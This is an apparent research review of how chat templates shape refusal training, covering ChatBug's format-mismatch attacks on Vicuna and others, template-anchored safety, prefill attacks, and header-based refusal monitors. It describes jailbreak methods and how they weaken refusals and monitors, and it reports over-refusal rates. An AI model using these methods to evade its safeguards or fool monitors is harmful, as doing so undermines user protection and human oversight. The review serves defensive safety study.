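# Varying chat templates and role markers in safety fine-tuning data

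## Chat templates, refusal training and what can be varied

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model, which answers messages, by training it on example conversations. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, which teaches the model to decline. The examples normally share one fixed layout, called a chat template, and refusals often weaken when the same request appears in a different layout. Several research groups have therefore trained models on more than one layout. They test whether refusal comes to depend on a request's content rather than its layout, and whether the model still follows instructions equally well in its normal layout.

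### From messages to one sequence

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no separate channel for the user's words, and predicts the next token. Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. According to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*, the model receives that list as one token sequence. The chat template converts the list by wrapping the messages in markers, many of which are special tokens (vocabulary entries that the developers reserve for this purpose).

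Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, give a compact notation for a conversation with one request. With slightly simpler letters it reads

x = b ⊕ u ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ a

where ⊕ joins pieces of text. The delimiter b opens a turn and e closes it. The role markers u and a name the user and the assistant, and m is the message itself. The last two pieces, b and a, form the assistant header: they open the assistant's turn and leave it empty, so that the natural continuation is a reply. Without the header a model may simply carry on writing the user's message, as Hugging Face warns.

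Even chat models built from the same base model can use different templates. Of two built from Mistral-7B, one puts markers before and after each user message, while the other labels every message with its speaker. A model's canonical template is the one it was trained with and that its developers intend people to use.

A chat template constrains the model, but the person sending the text does not have to follow it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can give it any text, and a developer can pick the wrong template by mistake. Hosted services give users less control over the template. Jiang and colleagues could not test altered templates on Gemini or Claude because those models' interfaces did not allow it.

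### Training on refusals

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a request m in its template f, then adjusts the model's weights so that a chosen reply y becomes more probable. The loss, which training pushes down, is

L(f) = average over pairs (m, y) of −Σₜ log p(yₜ | f(m), y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum includes only the tokens of the reply. The template and the request are context, written to the right of the bar, and training does not reward the model for predicting them. This matters when the markers are unusual, because the model should learn how to reply after an unusual marker without learning to write one.

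*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Late in the training of the base model, the team tried adding instruction data that contained special chat tokens. The resulting models wrote those tokens into their own answers, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer parse the answers. With the same template but ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score fell only to 46.02. The team attributed the problem to suddenly introducing tokens that had not appeared in pretraining.

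Refusal data can be tiny. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026)

In a study of agents that use tools, the whole training set consists of 80 harmful requests, paired in rotation with eight short refusals, and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. Each refusal appears ten times per pass, and training makes three passes. The harmless half is there because a model could otherwise learn to refuse short requests. *How I Aligned Your Model*, a 2026 study of multilingual safety training, adds ordinary instruction data because its safety data would otherwise pair short task requests almost only with refusals.

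Supervised fine-tuning seems to account for most of the reduction in unsafe answers in at least one model family. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the 7B Olmo 3 base model answered unsafely on 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test. The rate was 3.0% after the Instruct model's supervised stage and 3.9% in the final release. These checkpoints differ in much besides refusal data, so the drop can't be attributed to that data alone. Safety training can also target behavior other than refusal. OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse but moved GPT-5 Thinking to "safe-completion" training, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025).

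### Averaging over formats

Format augmentation changes one thing in this recipe. Instead of a single template, the developer picks a set of formats and gives each a probability q(f). Training then minimises the average

L_aug = Σ q(f) · L(f), summed over the formats f

Ordinary fine-tuning is the special case where the canonical template has probability 1. The reply y is the same in every format, so the objective rewards a model for responding to the content of the request.

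The objective is an average over formats, so it can be low even when the loss on one format is high. If one format has probability 0.1 and a loss of 2.0, and the loss on every other format is 0.1, the total is only 0.29. A format with probability zero contributes nothing to the objective, so the model's behaviour on it depends on generalisation, which the objective does not guarantee.

The set can include several kinds of template change. The mildest is to use another model's template, which keeps the structure of turns and roles but replaces every marker. A developer can also drop the delimiters, so that one turn runs into the next, or drop the role markers, or swap them so that the request appears in the assistant's turn. Plain format removes all the special tokens and leaves the raw request. A system instruction can go before or after the user's text, and in models that accept images,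 the image and text can swap positions. The *Olmo 3* accident suggests another option, spelling a marker in ordinary text instead of using its special token.

Researchers also use the word "template" for several other things. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use it for any string with a gap for the user's input, including written safety instructions. They call a layout with the model's special instruction tokens "chat mode" and one without them "text mode". In *chat templates*, a guide to the testing tool lm-evaluation-harness, the "prompt format" is the arrangement of the question and answer choices, which the chat template then wraps. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) varies the wording of the refusals, drawing each from 20 stock sentences to avoid overfitting to any one of them, but does not change the layout of the request.

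In this example, H is a harmful request, G is a harmless one (such as a question about repotting a houseplant), R is a refusal, and A is a helpful answer. Primed letters stand for another model's markers.

| Format | Harmful pair | Harmless pair |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical template | b u H e b a → R | b u G e b a → A |
| Another model's template | b′ u′ H e′ b′ a′ → R | b′ u′ G e′ b′ a′ → A |
| Swapped role markers | b a H e b u → R | b a G e b u → A |
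| Plain format | H → R | G → A |

A set of 1,000 pairs, 500 of them harmful, can keep half of each kind in the canonical template and split the rest evenly among the three other formats. The model then sees 500 canonical examples and about 167 in each of the other formats. Half the examples in every format are refusals, so only the content of the request, not its format, predicts whether the model should refuse.

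Suppose instead that the developer varies only the harmful pairs and leaves all 500 harmless ones canonical. All 250 altered examples now end in a refusal, compared with 250 of the 750 canonical ones. The rule "refuse whenever the format looks odd" therefore fits every altered example. A model that learned this rule would look very safe on a test containing only harmful requests, but it would also refuse harmless requests from anyone using a slightly wrong template.

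*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) provides some evidence that models pick up shortcuts of this kind. In its experiment, every reply in a safety dataset began with the same polite, neutral phrase. Models trained on this dataset refused more harmless requests than models trained on the same replies without the phrase. This is only an analogy, because the constant element was in the reply rather than the request's template, but it supports giving harmless examples the same spread of formats as harmful ones.

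The developer can pick each pair's format at random once, or pick again on every pass through the data. If the developer picks again on each of three passes, a given pair has a 58% chance of never appearing in plain format ((5/6)³ ≈ 0.58). This need not matter if the model generalizes from one pair to another, which the method already relies on. Rendering all 1,000 pairs in all four formats removes the randomness, but it produces 4,000 examples and cuts the canonical format's share to a quarter.

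### Measuring the result

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful response. The format gap is the ASR under an altered format minus the ASR under the canonical template. Jiang and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B on 520 harmful instructions and measured an ASR of 0.0% under the canonical template and 50.0% in plain format, a gap of 50 points. In two tests that used another model's template, the gaps were 1.5 and 0.2 points. The mean of the three gaps is 17.2 points, which is not close to any of them, so a study should report each format separately or at least give the worst result.

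The measured rates depend heavily on how responses are judged. For the figures above, a second language model acted as a moderator. Jiang and colleagues also used a cruder method that counts a response as harmful if it contains no stock refusal phrase, and by that count the plain-format gap was 64.3 points. One probable reason for the difference is that a model without an assistant header sometimes rambles or continues the request, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help. Lyu and colleagues use a stricter standard, in which GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counts as a success. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly.

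A model can close its format gap by refusing everything, so the test must also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. In results that Ettinger and colleagues collected, K2-V2 70B, an open model from another group, resisted 99.6% of the harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test but complied with only 5.7% of the harmless ones, an over-refusal rate of about 94%. It still had the highest average safety score in their comparison of large thinking models.

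If the training data includes the plain format, a low attack success rate (ASR) on that format may mean only that the model has learned four layouts instead of one. A low ASR on a format absent from training is better evidence that refusal depends on the content of the request. The test is stronger when that format differs more from the training formats. For example, a template missing one delimiter is a weak test for a model trained on templates missing the other. A fairer design would leave out each kind of change in turn, retrain, and test on the kind left out. The Olmo team held four safety benchmarks out of development, which tests refusal on new requests, but its evaluation appendix describes no held-out formats.

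Finally, the model must still do its ordinary tasks well in its canonical template, where a loss of skill would hurt most users. Fine-tuning can improve a skill in the templates it covers but weaken it in others. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics in one text-mode template, accuracy in that template rose from 9.10% to 33.99%, but accuracy in a second, more minimal text template fell from 15.31% to 6.06%.

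Benchmarks such as IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, can detect this. However, repeated runs of IFEval differed by a standard deviation of about 0.9 points in the Olmo team's measurements, so a change of half a point means little. Safety data can also change the score even when the format stays the same. In small trials for the Instruct model, adding safety data lowered the IFEval score from 61.7 to 56.0, but in trials for the Think model, which reasons before answering, it raised the score from 35.7 to 40.9. A model trained with format augmentation should therefore be compared with one trained on the same refusal data in the canonical template alone, not with the model before this training.

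### What developers report

Olmo 3 is the easiest recent recipe to check because the team released the data and code along with the weights. Three safety datasets supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts in the Instruct model's supervised mix, about 5%. Ettinger and colleagues describe how they filtered and mixed the data and replaced older completions. They do not report varying the format of the refusal data, either in their account of supervised fine-tuning or in the post-training appendix.

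Before it is trained on the chat template, the base model is trained on some instruction data that separates messages with double newlines. The team chose that layout to avoid the trouble with special tokens, not to make refusals more robust. For tool use, the team deliberately moved towards a single format, which it found crucial for stable behaviour. Developers who want reliable tool calls therefore have a reason to be wary of format augmentation.

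Smaller studies also tend to keep to the canonical template. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which aims to reduce over-refusal, uses each model family's official template in its safety fine-tuning. OpenAI specifies a format called harmony for its open-weight gpt-oss models, in a guide dated 5 August 2025, and warns that the models will not work correctly without it. Lyu and colleagues point out that Meta used a written safety prompt for the Llama 2-Chat evaluations in its technical report. Neither OpenAI's format requirement nor Meta's evaluation setup shows how the companies formatted their refusal data.

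## How refusal comes to depend on the template

Refusal training normally uses one template, so the same few tokens separate the request from the reply in every example. Llama-3 8B has five: a marker that ends the user's turn, three tokens that announce the assistant as the next speaker, and a blank line. The model computes an activation (a long list of numbers) for each token at every layer, using only that token and the text before it. Activations at tokens before the request therefore can't contain information about it, but activations at these five tokens can, even though the tokens themselves are the same for every request.

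There are reasons to expect the model to rely on the template tokens after the request when it refuses. Refusals tend to open with a few stock words, so whether the model refuses depends heavily on the first word of its reply. Fine-tuning computes the loss only on the reply, so the template tokens' activations can carry any information that helps produce it. A judgement of the request stored there is also at the same distance from the reply however long the request is. Reinforcement learning can reward a similar shortcut. If someone sends the request without those tokens, the model may fail to refuse.

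Some dependence on position is unavoidable. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) points out that the model computes the first reply token from the activation at the last position of the input, so the decision to refuse must be readable there. In plain format, that position is the end of the request. Training can't change this, but it can affect whether the last position gets its information straight from the words of the request or from template tokens that have already summarised them.

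### The refusal direction

Most work on this question uses a measurement from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens after each instruction. For template position i and layer ℓ they computed

r(i, ℓ) = μ(i, ℓ) − ν(i, ℓ)

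where μ is the mean activation over the harmful instructions and ν the mean over the harmless ones. Whatever the two sets share, including the template itself, cancels out. Five positions and 32 layers give 160 candidates for Llama-3 8B. The team kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a small validation set while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little. That vector is the refusal direction.

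Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with a harmful mean of (3, 1) and a harmless mean of (1, 1). The direction is the difference between them, (2, 0). Removing it sets the first number to zero for every input, so the activation no longer distinguishes the two groups. Adding it to a typical harmless activation gives (3, 1), the harmful mean.

In the real models, removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. The direction therefore affects whether a model refuses, rather than only correlating with harmful requests.

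Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from template tokens in the canonical template, and later studies often do the same. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), for example, takes it from Llama 2 at the marker that closes the user's instruction. A direction found there may not be the right one in another layout. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares requests that a model answers in conversation with requests that it carries out through a tool call. Harmfulness was readable in both cases, but along different directions. The study measured harmfulness because most of the models refused too consistently in conversation for a reliable estimate of a refusal direction. Further training, such as distillation from another model, can also shift the direction.

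In Olmo 3 7B, the refusal direction is mostly absent before the model sees a chat template. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) extracted a direction from the base model and compared it with one extracted from the finished chat model using the same kind of contrast. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.155. That is about twice the level expected by chance in activations with this spread, so the base model has a weak precursor and post-training builds most of the rest.

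Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much the activations vary at the template token where the model commits to a reply. In four models, they varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. Content tokens had more than 33 in the three models with a reported comparison. Some of this narrowness is expected because the token is the same in every prompt, but it still means that information about the request has to pass through fairly few dimensions at that point.

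### Template-anchored safety alignment

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template tokens after the request. They call this template-anchored safety alignment. They tested for it in six chat models: Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.2 3B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same token length so that the token positions lined up.

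Leong and colleagues first examined attention, the mechanism by which one position draws information from earlier ones. For each attention head (one of the many units that do this in parallel), they measured how much the last position attends to the instruction and to the template, and how this changes when the instruction is harmful. In Llama-3 8B, the average head moved 5 points of its attention away from the instruction and 4.5 points towards the template. In Llama-2 7B, it moved 17.8 points away from the instruction, but only 2.5 went to the template, while 15 went to the first token of the input. They suggest that heads attend to that token when they are not retrieving anything. The attention test is therefore weak evidence of anchoring in Llama-2 7B.

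Attention weights don't show how the model uses the information, so the team also intervened on it. They ran the model on a harmful instruction but replaced what the heads received from one region, either the template or the instruction, with what they would have received from it on the paired harmless instruction. They scored compliance using a difference-of-means direction at the last position, which separated harmful from harmless instructions with 98.7% accuracy. Replacing the template's contribution in a small number of influential heads moved the score a long way towards compliance, much further than replacing the instruction's contribution did. In most models, this difference remained as the team intervened on more heads.

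This result shows that most of the information that bears on refusal reaches the last position through the template tokens. It doesn't mean that the model ignores the instruction, because the template tokens had already encoded the harmful instruction, and patching the instruction's direct contribution left that encoding intact.

When the same replacement was kept up throughout the reply, the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench (a standard test set) about as often as they did under established attacks, and sometimes more often. This demonstrates the mechanism, but a chat user could not do it because it requires access to the model's internals. The result may also overstate how specific the mechanism is to safety. One patched reply opened with "A simple math problem!" before complying with a harmful request unrelated to mathematics. The phrase probably leaked from the harmless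 instruction. If so, the template tokens carry a summary of the whole request, and part of the effect of overwriting them is that the model responds as if it had been asked a different question.

Leong and colleagues tried to detach the safety check from the template. They took a harmfulness direction from one template position and used it to score the model's activations as it wrote its reply. Whenever a score passed a threshold, they added more of that direction, which pushes the model towards refusing. They tested this against AIM (a fixed role-play prompt), AmpleGCG (generated suffixes) and PAIR (repeated rewriting by another model).

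| Model | Attack | ASR without detaching | ASR with detaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The reductions are large, but Leong and colleagues chose the probe's layer and position using harmful replies that PAIR and AmpleGCG had produced on other requests. They didn't use AIM to make that choice, so its drop from 89.3% to zero on Gemma-2 is the cleanest result in the table. They report no over-refusal test, which is a real gap because the method works by pushing activations towards refusal. They acknowledge that the model keeps whatever shortcut it has learned, since its weights don't change.

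All of these attacks rewrite the request and leave the canonical template in place, so the experiments support an explanation of the format gap but don't measure the gap itself. The gaps that Jiang and colleagues measured for Llama-3 8B fit that explanation only in part. Anchoring would predict the 50-point gap in plain format. But if refusal depended on the exact canonical tokens, the gaps under another model's template should have been larger, and they were less than 2 points.

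A small case study by Leong and colleagues suggests a way to reconcile the two. When a prompt to Gemma-2 2B ended in a quotation mark, that mark carried information about harmfulness much as the template tokens did. Perhaps almost any token with little meaning of its own can carry this information if it comes after the request. Plain format also removes the cue to start a reply, so anchoring may not explain all of the 50 points.

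### Putting the header back

Leong and colleagues carried the template's safety signal into the reply, while *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) inserts the template tokens themselves. The method defends against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the assistant's reply and the model continues from it. In the undefended models the paper plots, a harmful prefill of just 25 tokens cut refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from about 100% to below 10%. After such a prefill, the model is already past the position where it usually refuses.

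The simpler version of their method needs no training. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software pauses the reply, copies the conversation and adds the assistant header to the copy, as if a new reply were about to begin. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens on the copy. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and gives the user the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and resumes the reply.

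The other version takes the activation at the inserted header and passes it to a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the activation's values with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 600,000 points sampled from harmful and benign replies. On validation data, it was more than 99.5% accurate across model families and clearly better than a classifier that uses the last token of the reply. The word "assistant" was often the best token to use. A bare newline was much less informative than tokens from the header.

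The following figures are for Gemma-2 9B after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens. "Deep alignment" is an earlier method that trains a model to refuse partway through a harmful reply.

| Method | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, JailbreakBench | Refusals, HEx-PHI | Refusals, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Deep alignment | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
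| Header inserted, model replies | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Header inserted, classifier reads it | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of prompts, and the check based on generated refusals wrongly flagged 6.2%. These rates count only the checks' own errors. Gemma-2 refused 14.0% of the same questions without either check, and users would still see those refusals.

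I would put less weight on the near-perfect classifier scores than on some other results. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful training replies came from a GPT model that the team had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and a model of this kind also wrote the test prefills. Part of the classifier's success could come from detecting that model's style. Style can't explain why the classifier on the header beat the one on the last reply token, because both used the same replies. It also applies less easily to the tests with adversarial prompts, where Gemma-2 wrote its own replies and the classifier cut the average ASR over four attacks from more than 50% to 2%.

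The header can also hold the information that a reply is harmful even when the model doesn't refuse. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2 on harmful replies, the classifier still stopped about 90% of prefill attacks. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, inserting the header often failed to produce a refusal, but the classifier still caught nearly everything.

### A shortcut to remove or a signal to use

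Leong and colleagues see the template as a weak point, since an attack that disturbs a few positions can disable refusal. For Zhang and colleagues it is a convenient place to find out what the model has already worked out. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a method for preserving refusals when a model samples its words more randomly, belongs with the second view. It takes a refusal score from the last token of the prompt. A linear readout at that token could also tell ten categories of harm apart, with an AUROC between 0.889 and 0.972. (AUROC is the chance that a random example from the category scores higher than a random example from outside it.)

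These views are compatible as descriptions of a model, but they imply different advice for developers. Which advice is right depends on whether the signal at the template is a judgement that the request is harmful or the model's decision to refuse. The two usually coincide, so Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts on which 15 chat models disagreed. A score that reflects only the request can't predict which of two models will refuse it. The scores were largely independent of each model's decision at the last token of the instruction, but followed it at the last template token.

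A model's plan to refuse is easier to detect than its judgement that a request is harmful. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor to raise the same number of false alarms as the model's own refusals. A monitor reading the last template token then caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the refusals, although part of this gain came from replies that refused or hedged in words the automatic count missed. Monitoring the instruction token worked less well. When the team reworded the requests, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harmfulness better than Latent Guard, an existing monitor that reads the instruction token, in every model they tested.

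This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the template as a monitor before the reply starts. If a prompt has persuaded the model to comply, the reading at the template will tend to say that all is well. Any-Depth Alignment partly avoids this by checking later, when the harmful text is already there to be read. Zhang and colleagues found that the header's activations separated harmful from benign conversations poorly just before the reply and better as the reply went on. (The 98.7% accuracy that Leong and colleagues measured before the reply came from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, which are easier to tell apart.)

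This is also a problem for retraining. A model that stopped relying on the template would have to rely more on the instruction tokens, and the information in those tokens is fragile under rewording. Refusal could stop depending on the format and still fail when someone phrases the request differently.

### What this predicts for format augmentation

If the template is a shortcut, training on varied formats should weaken it. A model trained on refusals that follow many different endings, or none, can't rely on five particular tokens. The ASR should fall in both trained and held-out formats, and replacing the template's activations should have less effect. Leong and colleagues also attribute the success of ordinary jailbreaks to anchoring, so if they are right, the model should resist PAIR and AmpleGCG better even in its canonical template.

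A model can learn to refuse correctly in every trained format while still depending on the template. It could keep using the template tokens wherever they appear and learn a separate mechanism for plain-format prompts, or it could rely on different tokens in each layout. Either would leave refusals in the canonical template as easy to disrupt as before. Testing on a held-out format might not reveal this, so the best check would be to repeat the patching experiment after training.

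If the template is mainly a useful signal, augmentation looks less attractive. Spreading refusal over many layouts might weaken the signal at the canonical header, or change its direction so that an existing classifier misclassifies it. The developer would at least have to refit and recheck the classifier. It might be better to leave the model alone and have the server insert the canonical header wherever a check is needed. If this view is right, inserting the header into a conversation that began in plain format would restore refusal without retraining. Zhang and colleagues tested prefills, adversarial prompts and fine-tuned models, but not altered templates, so this prediction is still a guess.

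A company that runs its own model can insert headers and stop replies, but someone who has downloaded the weights can switch these checks off, as Zhang and colleagues concede. Refusal that holds across formats would stay in the weights until someone trained or edited it out. The case for augmentation is therefore strongest for open-weight models and for developers who might use the wrong template by accident.

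## Vicuna retrained on altered and missing templates

ChatBug, a study by Jiang and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, was an early test of format augmentation. It measured how eight chat models handled harmful requests under altered templates, then retrained one of them, Vicuna 7B, to refuse such requests in altered formats. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and Vicuna's safety training was weak even then, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. The experiment is still useful because it measured general helpfulness as well as refusal under two kinds of altered format.

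### A missing template and a foreign one

The tests used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The foreign templates were Vicuna's template and OpenAI's ChatML. The table gives the ASR by refusal matching, the cruder method, which checks for stock refusal phrases.

| Model | Canonical template | Plain format | Vicuna's template | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5.6% | 90.6% | (canonical) | 52.3% |
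| Mistral 7B | 24.0% | 65.2% | 10.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.4% | 17.1% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.1% | 65.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6% | 86.5% | 86.2% | not reported |

Llama-3's ASR rose to 65.4% without the template but only to 1.3% under ChatML, so its refusals don't depend on its exact marker tokens. Llama-3's tokenizer doesn't treat ChatML's delimiters as special tokens and splits them into ordinary ones. Its refusals seem to require only a recognisable turn structure that ends with a label for the assistant. Both foreign templates have this structure, but plain format doesn't.

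Mistral refused more often under the foreign templates than under its own, possibly because its own template marks the user's message without naming the assistant.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers between templates, which holds for the two Llama models and Mistral. But Vicuna answered about half the requests under ChatML, and GPT-3.5, which their discussion of transfer leaves out, did as badly under Vicuna's template as with no template. Vicuna and Llama-2 share a vocabulary and split ChatML's markers identically, yet their ASRs were 52.3% and 5.6%, so tokenization doesn't explain the difference. How much refusal depends on the exact template therefore seems to come from each model's training. Similarly, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that one stray character after the template raised Vicuna 7B's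 ASR from 3% to 100%, but Llama-3 8B's only from 0% to 3%.

The gap between formats can also be small on direct requests but large on disguised ones. Llama-2 answered only 17.1% of the direct requests in plain format. When Jiang and colleagues wrapped the requests in ready-made jailbreak text from the tool GPTFuzzer, the ASR was 9.0% under the canonical template and 99.2% in plain format. They didn't repeat this test on the retrained Vicuna.

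### The training data

The team chose to retrain Vicuna because it had the highest average ASR of the open models. They took AdvBench requests, added versions in altered formats and paired them with a single predefined refusal. The data also included requests with the start of the model's reply already written. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, for 5 or 20 epochs (passes through the data). They used rank 16, an initial learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32.

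The appendix describes splitting the harmful requests into 60% for training and 40% for testing before making the altered versions. The main text describes making the altered versions first and then splitting the enlarged dataset, which could put the same request in training in one format and in the test in another. The team probably followed the appendix, which is more specific and describes the sounder procedure.

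Neither account lists the altered templates used in training. Both describe the examples only as coming from the "format mismatch" attack, a category that covers plain format, ChatML and Vicuna's template. The instructions Jiang and colleagues published with their code cover how to run the attacks but not the training. ChatML may therefore have been used in training or held out, and the interpretation of the results depends on which.

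The two main runs apparently included no harmless requests. The appendix describes three more runs that mixed in harmless examples from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, but doesn't give their format.

The test set also seems smaller than the stated 40% of the dataset, which would be 208 of 520 requests. A rate of 1.3% appears several times, which is impossible with 208 requests. Every rate in the two main runs fits 156 requests, or 30% of the dataset, and 1.3% would then mean two harmful replies.

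### Refusal after retraining

The next table compares the retrained model with two defences that don't change Vicuna's weights. Self-Reminder adds instructions before and after the request, telling the model to behave responsibly. SafeDecoding (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a second copy of the model with extra refusal training. For the first two tokens of the reply, it shifts the original model's probabilities towards that copy's. The first ASR in each cell comes from refusal matching, and the one in parentheses comes from the moderator model.

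| Vicuna 7B | Canonical template | Plain format | ChatML | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.6% (3.7%) | 90.6% (40.4%) | 52.3% (37.9%) | 6.70 or 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 5.4% (5.8%) | 23.3% (16.3%) | 3.8% (2.7%) | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.2% (0.0%) | 75.4% (55.0%) | 5.0% (3.3%) | 5.93 |
| Retrained, 5 epochs | 1.3% (0.0%) | 1.3% (2.6%) | 35.3% (33.3%) | 6.15 |
| Retrained, 20 epochs | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 6.02 |

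Training for five epochs nearly closed the gap in plain format by both measures, but it helped much less with ChatML. There, the rate of harmful replies fell 17 points by refusal matching but only 4.6 points by the moderator, from 37.9% to 33.3%. With 156 test requests, the standard error of the 4.6-point difference is about 4 points, so the true rate may not have changed.

After 20 epochs, Jiang and colleagues found no harmful replies in any of these three formats. Zero out of 156 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, which would still be a large improvement. This would be fairly good evidence that refusal had spread beyond the trained formats if ChatML was held out, but if ChatML was in the training set, the model may have just needed more passes to learn it.

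The runs with harmless examples suggest that ChatML was absent from training, or at least rare. The ASRs in the table below were again measured by refusal matching.

| Mixed run | Plain format | ChatML | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 5 epochs | 0.6% | 89.5% | 5.37 |
| 80%, 5 epochs | 0.6% | 33.3% | 6.36 |
| 80%, 20 epochs | 0.6% | 28.9% | 5.26 |

The appendix first describes these percentages as the share of harmless examples, but later gives 80% as the share of harmful ones. The second reading fits the results better, since the 80% run at 5 epochs closely matches the main run that had only refusals.

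On that reading, training mostly on harmless examples left refusal intact in the canonical and plain formats but raised the ASR under ChatML from 52.3% to 89.5%. The moderator's figures also show a rise, from 37.9% to 79.5%. This model's refusals still depended on the format. The zero ASR under ChatML was fragile too. When harmless examples made up a fifth of the data, the ASR was 28.9% after 20 epochs.

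One explanation is that 20 passes over data containing only refusals taught Vicuna to refuse almost anything in an unfamiliar layout. Jiang and colleagues didn't test harmless requests in altered formats, so their results can't rule this out. Including such requests in the training data, as a later experiment on vision-language models did, would have made refusing everything in those formats a less useful shortcut.

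The results also look better because the training and test requests are similar. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that more than 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another request at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Under a random 60/40 split, a test request with one near-duplicate has a 60% chance that the duplicate is in the training set. With three near-duplicates, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 94%. The low ASRs therefore show that Vicuna learned to refuse this family of requests in new layouts, but they are weaker evidence that it would refuse harmful requests in general.

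### Whether safety cost helpfulness

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the retraining works but sharply reduces performance, which they present as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. They measure performance with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10.

The size of the drop depends on which starting score is right. The original Vicuna scores 6.70 in the comparison of defences but 6.28 in the appendix. The drop is 0.55 points after 5 epochs and 0.68 after 20 if measured from 6.70, or 0.13 and 0.26 if measured from 6.28.

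The higher figure may come from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, a team that included all five ChatBug authors. That work reported 6.70 for undefended Vicuna and 6.63 with SafeDecoding. The ChatBug study, using SafeDecoding's default settings, reported 5.93 for the same defence. This 0.70 gap is slightly larger than the biggest loss attributed to retraining. If the ChatBug team reused the 6.70 but scored the defended models afresh, perhaps with a different version of the judge, every defence would appear to lower the score.

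MT-Bench scores vary a great deal with the judge. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models grade Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen's average score ranged from 5.99 to 8.39. Even with a fixed judge, the 95% margin of error on a single run was between 0.15 and 0.27 points, so the margin on the difference between two such runs would be roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Vicuna is a weaker model than Qwen, and its scores are probably at least as noisy. A loss of 0.13 is therefore within the noise and one of 0.26 is borderline, but losses of 0.55 and 0.68 would be real if the same judge gave both scores in each comparison.

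MT-Bench is also poor at separating similar models, and a model and its retrained copy are usually similar. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that differences between ten current frontier models accounted for only 2.8% of the variance in their MT-Bench scores.

Of the other defences, Self-Reminder scored 6.07, between the two retrained models, and SafeDecoding scored lower than both. By the study's figures, retraining Vicuna reduced its helpfulness about as much as adding a written reminder to its prompt did, but retraining protected the plain format far better.

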